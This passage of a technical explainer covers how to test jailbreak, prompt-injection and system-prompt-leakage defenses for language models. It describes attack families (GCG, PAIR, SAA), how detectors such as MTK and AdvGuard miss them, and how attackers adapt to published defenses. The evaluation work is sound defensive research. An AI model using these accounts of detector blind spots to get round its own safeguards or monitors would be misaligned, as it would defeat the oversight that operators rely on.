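| Mechanism | Two programs search for the same kind of text by slightly different methods | State in a sentence why each attack works, and merge those with the same sentence |
| Template | The same bedtime story surrounds a different request | Delete the requests and compare what remains |
| Generating program | One language model wrote both sets | Look up the program, its settings and its starting examples |
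| Harmful request | Both sets ask how the same film ends | Delete the wrappers and compare the requests |
| Language | Every prompt is in English | Translate some of the held-out attacks |
| Channel | Every attack arrives as a chat message | Move some of them into emails or documents |

A near-duplicate search finds the most obvious overlaps. One common version lists every run of three consecutive words in each prompt and computes the Jaccard similarity, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of runs the two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either. "Tell me a bedtime story about how the film ends" has eight such runs. If a tester changes "film" to "movie", six of them stay the same, and J is 6/10, or 0.6. Unrelated prompts score close to 0. But a translation or a thorough paraphrase also scores close to 0, so testers also need to compare meanings, for example with a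 model that turns each prompt into a vector.

Merging requests that ask for the same thing in different words can shrink a dataset considerably. When *HarmBench* did this for AdvBench, the source of harmful requests in several of the studies above, it found only 58 distinct behaviors. A random split of AdvBench will put many of those behaviors in both the training and test sets.

If a generator's outputs vary enough, searching the text of the attacks won't reveal that they share it, so a tester has to read how the attacks were made. *HarmBench*, for instance, runs several older attacks in versions that follow the paper introducing a newer one, GCG. These versions are closely related, although their names suggest that they were invented separately.

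Testers can also hold out families and requests at the same time. Suppose they have six families and apply each to the same 50 requests, which gives 300 prompts. They train on five families and 40 requests, or 200 prompts. The remaining 100 prompts fall into three groups: 50 with a familiar family and a new request, 40 with a new family and a familiar request, and 10 that are new in both respects. If the defense does well on the 40 and badly on the 10, it was probably relying on familiar requests. The most demanding group is also the smallest, so testers have to repeat the test with other families and requests held out.

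### R2D2, a defense trained against one attack

*HarmBench* introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), an early example of a defense trained on one attack and tested on many. The training attack was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string that makes a chosen answer more likely. GCG guides this search with the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output.

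Fixed examples of GCG would have gone stale as the model learned. The researchers instead kept a pool of 180 attack prompts, and GCG went on improving them against the model during training. Let f(t | x) be the probability that the model gives to the attacker's target text t after prompt x. For each attack prompt, the training minimized

−log(1 − f(t | x)) − log f(refusal | x),

plus an ordinary loss on harmless conversations. The expression gets larger when the model finds the target text likely or a refusal unlikely, so training pushes the model in the opposite direction to GCG.

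The table gives attack success rates on all of HarmBench's text requests. Zephyr 7B is a similar model without the defense.

| Attack | What happens to the harmful request | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | A program adds text to it | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| PEZ | A program adds text to it | 62.5% | 2.9% |
| GBDA | A program adds text to it | 62.8% | 0.2% |
| UAT | A program adds text to it | 62.3% | 0.0% |
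| AutoPrompt | A program adds text to it | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | A program adds text to it | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human jailbreaks | People wrote a template around it | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Zero-shot | A language model rewrites it | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| PAP | A language model rewrites it | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Stochastic few-shot | A language model rewrites it | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites it | 58.8% | 48.0% |
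| TAP | A language model rewrites it | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 was not trained against PEZ, GBDA, UAT or AutoPrompt, yet it stopped nearly all attacks from these methods. All four use gradients to search for text, as GCG does, so by the experimental test described above they and GCG are one family for this defense. In PAIR, a language model keeps revising a prompt based on the target's answers. PAIR and TAP both succeeded almost as often against R2D2 as against the undefended model.

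The researchers noted that R2D2 improved on Zephyr against every attack, but by less against attacks unlike GCG. They suggested that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks. Similarity to GCG doesn't fully explain the results, because R2D2 also did fairly well against human jailbreaks, which have little in common with an automatic search. A possible explanation is that R2D2 learned to refuse requests whose original wording was still in the prompt. It did well when the attack only added text to the request, and mostly badly when a language model reworded it, though the zero-shot attack is an exception.

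*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* later reported a 100% success rate against R2D2, as judged by GPT-4, using attacks adapted to each model. R2D2's low figure for GCG was correct, but it covered only one family of attacks.

### AttentionSwitch, trained without any jailbreaks

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defense, does much better on attack families that its developers left out of training. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts 20% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. It multiplies each selected head's output by a factor between 1/5 and 5, which depends on what the head is processing. Training determines which heads it selects and how it sets the factors, so that the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones as before.

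In the main experiment, they trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were split equally among plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. They tested on 235 new prompts of each of nine types, six of which were absent from training, and the defended models rejected 96.58% on average. But five of those six types (PEZ, UAT, AutoPrompt, GBDA and a version of GCG that works on many requests) use gradients to search for attack text, as GCG does. Only PAIR was a new family, so this experiment gives little evidence about whether the defense works against new attack mechanisms.

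In a second experiment, Obidov and colleagues retrained the defense with 15 plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks, and the average was almost the same, at 96.44%. The table groups the nine types by mechanism and averages over the five models in the study.

| Test prompts | Rejected with no defense | Rejected after training on plain requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4% | 99.3% |
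| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| Six gradient-based attacks | 74.1% | 96.7% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% |
| All nine types | 71.2% | 96.4% |

The undefended models already rejected 71% of the test prompts, so only the increase above that rate can be credited to the defense. The increase is still large, and on OpenChat-3.5, the weakest model, the rejection rate rose from 43% to 93%. The average gain is larger when attacks are counted by mechanism. If human-written jailbreaks, gradient-based attacks and PAIR have equal weight and plain requests are excluded, the average rejection rate is 60% without the defense and 95% with it.

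The experiment shows that AttentionSwitch doesn't need examples of an attack to resist it. For two of the models, examples may even have lowered resistance. DeepSeek rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests, but only 72.8% after training that included some human-written jailbreaks. For OpenChat, the figures were 85.1% and 74.0%. With so few training prompts, the choice of examples evidently matters a good deal.

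The result has several possible explanations. The defense may have become better at recognizing harmful requests. Gradient-based attacks generally leave the request readable and add a string to it, so the plain requests used in training were closer to the tests than the phrase "no jailbreaks" suggests. Training and test prompts also came from the same four public collections: WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench. With only 15 harmful training prompts, exact repeats can't explain much of the result, but a shared style or range of topics might.

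Alternatively, the defense may have made the models more likely to refuse requests in general. This effect is probably not large, because the defended models still answered 98.5% of ordinary requests, down from 99.1%, and refused 10.3% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 8.6%. However, those harmless prompts didn't have jailbreak wrappers, so the defended models might still refuse anything that looks odd.

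Two more tests would help tell these explanations apart. One would put harmless requests inside the same wrappers. A defense that recognizes harmful requests should let them through, while one that reacts to odd text should refuse many of them. The other would use attacks that hide the request, such as ciphers and translations, which Obidov and colleagues mention as known attacks but leave out of the nine. If the defense needs to read the request, it should do worse on those.

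They did run a different, harder test, again after training only on plain requests. When they ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, the average rejection rate for the two attacks fell from 94.7% to 85.2%. The failure rate almost tripled, even though both attacks were already in the test set.

### A detector of system-prompt leakage

A system prompt is a developer's hidden instructions to a model. In a leakage attack, a user tries to make the model reveal them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for attackers who spread their effort over many questions.

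AdvGuard first scores each question separately and blocks the obvious attacks. It then turns the remaining questions into vectors and links each one to the most similar earlier question in the session if their similarity exceeds a threshold, so that related questions form clusters. For each cluster of at least 30 questions, AdvGuard adds up the similarities on the links and checks whether the total is unusually high. If it is, a small neural network decides whether the cluster is an attack. The network receives only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words of the questions.

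Nayan and colleagues tested it on four attack families, leaving out each in turn. Each test had about 2,000 graphs (the link diagrams the network takes as input), half from attacks and half from harmless use.

| Family left out | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LeakAgent | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| PLeak | 99.90% | 0.00% |
| PromptFuzz | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Zhang et al. | 100.00% | 0.00% |
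| Mean | 99.98% | 0.00% |

The 99.90% for PLeak means about one missed graph in 1,000. The test shows that the network can recognize the clusters from any one of these attacks after training only on the other three, which is a stronger result than a random split could give.

But the four families may be nearly indistinguishable to the network, which can only observe how repetitive the questions are. One family paraphrases repeatedly, one optimizes, one uses a trained attack agent and one makes random changes, but all four are automated and send many similar questions. A person who tries ten unrelated tricks on the cinema's chatbot would produce a very different pattern.

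Another experiment in the same paper partly supports this reading. On three collections of conversations, the check for unusually high totals caught more than 99% of the attack questions without the neural network. The network mainly reduced false alarms, for instance from 6.7% to 3.2% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. So the amount of repetition was nearly enough to find the attacks. In a further experiment, however, a simple network given summary figures but no links averaged only 40% accuracy, against almost 100% for the full version. The arrangement of the links may therefore carry extra information, although the low figure is hard to reconcile with how well the totals worked.

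The absence of false alarms also calls for caution, because the researchers held out whole families of attacks but split the harmless prompts at random. The harmless half of each test was therefore no harder than in an ordinary random split. In their other experiments, the false-positive rate reached 3.4%, both on school mathematics problems and on real conversations. Questions that naturally resemble each other seem to cause AdvGuard more false alarms than the zeros suggest.

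If repetition explains the result, a classifier given only the number of questions in a cluster and their average similarity should score about as well on the same held-out families. Testers could also collect harmless sessions that match the attacks in size and similarity, such as someone revising one paragraph 40 times. A detector that relies on repetition would flag these sessions. Finally, testers could include attackers who ask few questions or vary them widely. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that AdvGuard may miss very short sessions and highly varied questions.

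They also placed AdvGuard in front of four models and let PLeak and LeakAgent react to its refusals. The attacks recovered the exact system prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without a defense. This is good evidence that the detector disrupts those two attacks, but both belong to the four families above, and neither was designed to keep its questions dissimilar.

### What an average over families hides

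In an invented example, a detector faces 200 prompts from each of six attack families, A to F. It detects 100% of A, B and C, 95% of D, 90% of E and 15% of F. The mean is 83%, but an attacker who discovers F gets past the detector 85% of the time and has no reason to use anything else.

The mean is correct only if attackers use all six families equally often. If a share w of attackers use F and the rest are split evenly among the other five, the detection rate is 97% − 82% × w, which is 56% when half of attackers use F.

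The mean also depends on how the tester counts families. If the tester splits A into three families by listing three similar programs separately, the mean rises to 87.5% without any change in the detector. Similar counting helped R2D2. Its average attack success rate over *HarmBench*'s 16 text-based tests was 19%, and only two open models in the paper's comparison had a lower average. Seven of the 16 tests used gradient-based attacks, where R2D2's average was below 3%. Its average over the other nine was 31%, and TAP succeeded 61% of the time. A table of every family's result, with the worst one clearly visible, avoids the problem.

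The 1,200 prompts also provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent prompts would, because prompts in one family tend to succeed or fail together. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. If r is 0, each prompt is a separate piece of evidence, but if r is 1, testing one prompt is enough to know the outcome for its whole family.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each outcome has variance σ², the average of m outcomes from one family has variance

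(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is the variance divided by what it would be if the prompts were independent. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. With m = 200 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 1,200 prompts are about as informative as 12 independent ones (1,200 / 100.5).

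Treating the prompts as independent gives the 83% average a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The design effect raises it to about 11 points with an r of 0.5. The six detection rates imply a higher r, about 0.7, which would leave the equivalent of 8 or 9 independent prompts.

Writing more prompts for the same families barely helps. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent prompts approaches the number of families divided by r, which is 6 / 0.5 = 12 here, and 200 prompts per family already nearly reach that limit. Writing only 20 prompts for each of 12 families would produce 240 prompts instead of 1,200, but they would be equivalent to about 23 independent ones.

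The same reasoning applies to AdvGuard, which was tested on about 4,000 attack graphs from four families. At r = 0.5, those graphs would count as about 8 independent ones. Because r can't be estimated from results that are almost all 100%, it is simpler to treat each family as one observation. If 30% of all leakage families could evade the detector, there would still be a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that it would catch all four families in a random sample. This calculation assumes a random choice, but researchers pick families that have published code, and attackers look for families that work.

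## Thresholds, averages, automated judges and small samples

Even a well-designed test on new attack families can produce an accurate number that misleads readers about how a defense will perform in use. One example is MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics), the jailbreak detector built without using any jailbreaks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested its released code in detail in *Beyond AUROC* and got nearly the same AUROC as MTK's developers. But once they chose a threshold, as any operator must, the detector either flagged far more harmless prompts or missed far more attacks than its developers had reported.

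### How MTK works and what its developers claimed

MTK compares each new prompt with a fixed bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half openly malicious. At every layer of the model, it sorts the reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and finds the k nearest harmless ones (k is normally 10). Their average position in the sorted list is

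r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k,

where mⱼ is the number of malicious reference prompts that come before the j-th harmless one. If the ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless, r is 5.5. If three malicious prompts come before all ten, r is 8.5. An anomaly detector, fitted only to harmless prompts, turns the values of r from all layers into one score. MTK flags a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold.

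*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports a true-positive rate of 95% on Llama 2 against a single attack, GCG, with a false-positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts and 2% on harmless prompts that sound alarming. The developers set the threshold for this result on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. The paper also reports a mean AUROC of 0.940 over ten attacks and four models, but the harmless prompts for that figure came from ToxicChat, which contains prompts real users typed into a chatbot. The 5% false-positive rate therefore applies to tidy instructions like Dolly's, while an operator needs to know the rate for real users.

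### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internals: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe. They ran each on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against the twelve jailbreak families in MTK's release. All the attacks were published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

To keep false positives at 5%, a developer scores harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. The rate stays at 5% on other prompts only if they score similarly. With a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts, MTK flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts on Llama 2, which agrees with its developers' figure. On ToxicChat, the same procedure gave false-positive rates of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model.

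A likely reason for the gap is that Dolly also supplies 300 of the 800 harmless prompts in MTK's reference bank. Dolly prompts closely resemble the bank and get low scores, which pulls the threshold down. The small number of Dolly prompts doesn't explain the gap. By chance, a threshold set from 200 prompts might produce a false-positive rate of up to about 9%, and thresholds set from equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false positives on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did.

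The other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat, the collection of real conversations, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. (The 20 include a fifth detector, which ignores the model's internals and flags improbable text.)

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, false positives returned to about 5%, but MTK caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, its average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The last two columns of the table use thresholds set on real users' prompts.

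| Model | MTK's false positives on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Mean AUROC | Mean detection, 5% budget | Mean detection, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

No operator with real users can get both the high detection rate from the Dolly threshold and the 5% false-positive rate. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, which Tehabsim and colleagues consider more realistic for a deployed system, the highest average detection rate for any of the four internal detectors was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama 3. MTK's 36.9% on Vicuna slightly overstates its performance at that target, because its actual false-positive rate there was 2.0%.

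### High AUROC with almost no detection

Some failures are larger than the averages show. In one attack family, SAA, each prompt combines a fixed template with an optimized string of characters. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family but detected only 0.2% of the prompts at the 5% budget.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at a low false-positive rate. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed is above every attack's score, so the detector catches none of them. In general, if the allowed false-positive rate is α, a detector can have an AUROC as high as 1 − α and still catch nothing. For a rate of 1%, that is an AUROC of 0.99.

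Results are also fragile when attacks cluster near the threshold. On Llama 2, MTK detected 11.4% of SAA prompts at an actual false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. A slightly different sample of harmless prompts could have changed the detection rate substantially. MTK's failure to detect the attack on Llama 3 was more stable.

The SAA prompts in MTK's release all make the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a second set with 850 different requests. MTK still detected only 0.7% on Llama 3. When they deleted the optimized strings, it detected 96.9%, so the strings had been preventing detection. On three of the four models, fewer malicious neighbors came ahead of the harmless ones for SAA prompts than for ordinary harmless prompts. MTK measures how unusual a prompt's neighbors are, which is different from how malicious the prompt is.

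There were gaps besides SAA. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget. The prompt injection detectors PromptGuard and Attention Tracker also have high AUROCs but poor error rates. By contrast, the simple detector of improbable text caught every SAA prompt on three models, even at a 1% budget, though its average detection rate over all twelve families was no more than about 17%. An operator might therefore benefit from combining detectors with different weaknesses, but couldn't tell this from their AUROCs.

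### What happens when the reference prompts change

Detection of one attack family can also depend on which prompts are in the reference bank. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They set a new 5% threshold each time. Each figure in the table is an average over three reference banks.

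| Model | SAA: original bank | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-like prompts added | Other 11 families: original bank | Other 11: control | Other 11: SAA-like prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100.0% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

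On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new prompts raised SAA detection from almost zero to 100% but lowered average detection of the other families by about 6 or 7 points compared with the control. On Llama 2, SAA detection rose with no such loss. On Mistral, the change did not help and severely reduced detection of the other families. A developer who patches a detector against a new attack therefore needs to retest it on the old ones.

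The random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, also matters. In MTK's code, it determines the reference bank, the sample of test attacks and the anomaly detector. The developers released one seed for each model. Tehabsim and colleagues compared these with other seeds and found that, by mean AUROC, the released seed ranked second of 50 on Llama 2 and first on the other three models. Four seeds picked at random would do that well about once in 3 million tries. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds. If the developers compared seeds on the test attacks, those attacks were not truly unseen.

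The mean AUROC varied little from seed to seed, but the choice of seed can completely change the result for a single attack family. On Mistral, MTK detected 100% of SAA prompts with the released seed, but between 0% and 100% with other seeds, with a median of 30.3%. The range was just as wide when only the reference bank changed. A single run can't reveal this variation, so claims about this type of detector should be based on many draws of the reference data.

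### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain as many attacks as harmless prompts, but attacks may be a tiny share of inputs in deployment. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 90% of attacks (its TPR) and 1% of harmless inputs (its FPR). Out of a million inputs, it flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless inputs. Only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

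That share is the detector's precision. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The same detector has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half attacks. Precision from a balanced test, and F1, which depends on it, are therefore poor guides to performance in a system with few attacks. MTK's developers used balanced tests and report that, at an FPR of 1% on Llama 2, MTK detected 74% of GCG attacks with a precision of 99%. At the same detection rate and FPR, the precision would be about 7% if 1 in 1,000 inputs were an attack.

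In the example, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. The MTK paper tested a similar limit, 0.1%, at which the detector caught 19% of GCG attacks. The paper reports that all the methods it compared struggled at this level.

How much low precision matters depends on what the operator does after a flag. An operator who asks the user to rephrase may be able to accept 11 false alarms for every real attack, but one who sends every flag to a human reviewer or suspends the account each time probably can't.

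### Errors by automated judges

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack prompts it flags, including prompts that would have failed anyway. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt injection detectors, therefore runs injections through two small models to find out which ones the models follow. It also runs the same documents without the injections and subtracts the rate at which the models still show the behavior the injections ask for.

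In jailbreak evaluations, the automated judge that decides whether an answer is harmful can be wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that the *HarmBench* judge had labeled harmful and found that only 3 contained harm that someone could act on. With so small a sample, the true share of such answers among those labeled harmful could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%. They used a stricter standard than the judge, so some of the other 37 answers may still have been improper. They interpret their results as detection of attack prompts, not as prevention of harm.

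Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true attack success rate, and the judge has a true-positive rate TPR and a false-positive rate FPR, then on average

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. A judge with good overall accuracy can therefore make two equally safe systems look different.

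The formula also shows why a very low ASR is hard to measure. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and a defense lowers the true ASR from 50% to 2%. The measured ASR falls only from 50% to 11.6%, which makes the defense look worse than it is, because 9.8 of those 11.6 percentage points are false alarms.

The judge's errors can also favor the defense. Suppose the judge counts many of the undefended model's evasive or useless answers as harmful but recognizes all of the defended model's plain refusals. The measured drop in attack success will then include many answers that were never harmful. If only 3 of 40 apparent successes were real, a defense that eliminated all 40 would have prevented 3 harmful answers.

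*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels for more than 6,000 responses to direct requests and several attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges on average did only slightly better than chance. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, generates many responses and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful. In one comparison it appeared to be the strongest attack, but after a correction for the judge's false alarms it was the weakest.

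This result is less general than the title suggests, because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. That judge had filtered out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The study therefore shows that judges do badly on doubtful cases, but it can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

A model's answers to the same prompt also vary. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) generated ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 models and had a judge score every response from 0 to 1. For most prompts, all ten scores were the same or close, but for nearly one prompt in five, they included both a 0 and a 1. A tester who generates one response per prompt will record some of these as failed jailbreaks, although an attacker can try again.

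| Error | Effect on the claim for the defense |
|---|---|
| The judge raises false alarms equally often with and without the defense | The defense looks weaker than it is |
| The judge raises false alarms mainly on the undefended model | The reduction looks larger than it is |
| The judge misses harmful answers from the defended model | The defense looks stronger than it is |
| The tester generates only one response per prompt | The defense looks stronger against an attacker who can retry |

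Angell and colleagues warn that weaker judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Researchers can find out which errors their judge makes by having people label a separate sample of answers for each model, attack and defense, including answers the judge marked as safe.

### What zero successes can establish

A tester who records no successful attacks has not shown that the success rate is zero. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

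p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) uses the exact version and obtains an upper limit of 0.300% for zero successes in 998 trials. It also warns against bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. Every resample of a list of zeros contains only zeros, so the estimated uncertainty is wrongly zero.

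Circuit breakers are a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (*AmpleGCG-Plus*, 2024) tested the defense on Llama 2 with a program that generates attack strings, and broke it on none of 100 harmful requests. When they expanded the test to all 520 requests in AdvBench, they broke it on 10, or 1.9%.

The two results are consistent, because zero failures in 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A random 100 of the 520 requests would miss all ten failures about 12% of the time. However, Kumar and colleagues had trained their program on some of the 520, which may have made those requests easier to attack.

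A test with no failures is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares pairs of possible failure rates for a test of 520 prompts. A result of zero failures favors a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favors 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A moderately large test can therefore rule out common failures, but not rare ones that would do great harm.

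Kaur also shows that the quality of an attack can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose a skilled attack campaign would break a weak defense 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. One failed campaign would multiply the odds that the defense is strong by 9. If ordinary test prompts each had a 0.1% chance of success against the weak defense and a 0.05% chance against the strong one, about 4,400 of them would have to fail in a row to provide as much evidence. An attack that would always fail against both defenses provides no evidence about which one is being tested, however often a tester repeats it.

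The rule of three also assumes independent attempts from the same population of attacks that the claim covers. Rewordings of one jailbreak are not independent, and testing more of them does not limit the success rate of a different attack family. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published results and finds that their counts mean different things. One developer's result comes from repeated runs of a single task, which are not independent tests of many tasks. The paper also points out that a reported 0% may not be an exact zero if the developer gives neither the denominator nor the rounding rule. For example, two successes in 500 attempts round to 0%.

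### Why refusals of harmless requests belong beside the ASR

A low attack success rate (ASR) is evidence of a good defense only if the defense blocks attacks much more often than harmless requests. A chatbot that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, and a filter that blocks half of all inputs at random halves the ASR even though it can't recognize an attack.

The choice of harmless requests also matters. The MTK paper set several detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary Dolly prompts, then tested them on OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but sound alarming, as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods might. The paper also retrained MTK's competitors with extra OR-Bench prompts labeled as harmless.

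| Detector | GCG attacks detected | Ordinary prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | Last figure after retraining | GCG attacks detected after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% | 26% | 99% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 27% | 23% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 41% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | – | – |

SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check prompts, has the highest detection rate and a low false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. But it also blocks more than half of the harmless questions that sound alarming, which often come from people with a legitimate reason to ask about crime, drugs or illness. A reader who saw only the first two figures would choose SelfDefend over the others without learning about this problem. Retraining reduced the problem for SelfDefend without lowering its detection rate, but retraining SaP improved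 its handling of these questions by two points and cut its detection rate almost in half.

MTK's own 2% was measured on new examples from a familiar source, because its reference bank already contained 200 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The Dolly threshold had the same weakness. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK's false-positive rate more than doubled when the ordinary prompts came from real users. The OR-Bench result doesn't show whether the rate for alarming but harmless questions would be any more stable if real users had written them.

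## Evaluations in which the attacker adapts to the defense

Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on published jailbreaks whose writers had no reason to evade it. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester acts as a real attacker could, reading the paper that describes a detector, running its released code and changing a prompt until the detector's score drops below the threshold.

Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defense works. The rule goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An operator can replace a leaked key faster than they can build a new system to replace a leaked design. Attackers can easily learn the designs of AI defenses, because researchers publish them and companies release the code. They can also infer a good deal from what a system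 refuses. If the cinema's filter blocks any message that mentions a grandmother, it will work only until one visitor notices the pattern and tells the others.

Nasr and colleagues follow this rule and also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works at all rather than how much computing power it takes to break. They accept that a defense may rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. A defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

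### How defenses for image classifiers fell

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting such images and bypassed all of them. An attacker can search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a common reason why other defenses had looked strong. Many attack programs follow a model's gradients. Some defenses made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, so the programs failed and the models seemed safe. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke more published defenses with attacks tailored to each one.

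Two years later, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) could name only one approach without a mathematical guarantee that had lasted, which was strict adversarial training. In this method, developers keep generating new attacks against the model while they train it. R2D2, the defense trained against GCG, works the same way. Nasr and colleagues point out that even this method protects only against the kind of attack that the developers generate, which fits R2D2's poor results against PAIR and TAP.

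Some researchers argue that language-model defenses are now tested less rigorously than image defenses were a decade ago. With images, a program that needs little computation finds attacks better than any person can. Text is harder to search: the standard GCG attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of only 20 tokens. Many researchers therefore use fixed collections of prompts, or run a standard attack briefly without adapting it to the defense.

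### Twelve language-model defenses attacked again

In a paper accepted to USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues tested defenses against four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, as GCG does. The second was a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its attacks came closer to success. The third was a language model that repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks found so far, with a limit of 800 queries. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defense, they chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

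They ran the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace for AI agents. The table compares it with AgentDojo's built-in fixed attack, on agents that use two models. The first two defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defenses are filters, and MELON is a hidden check.

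| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search attack | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search attack | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
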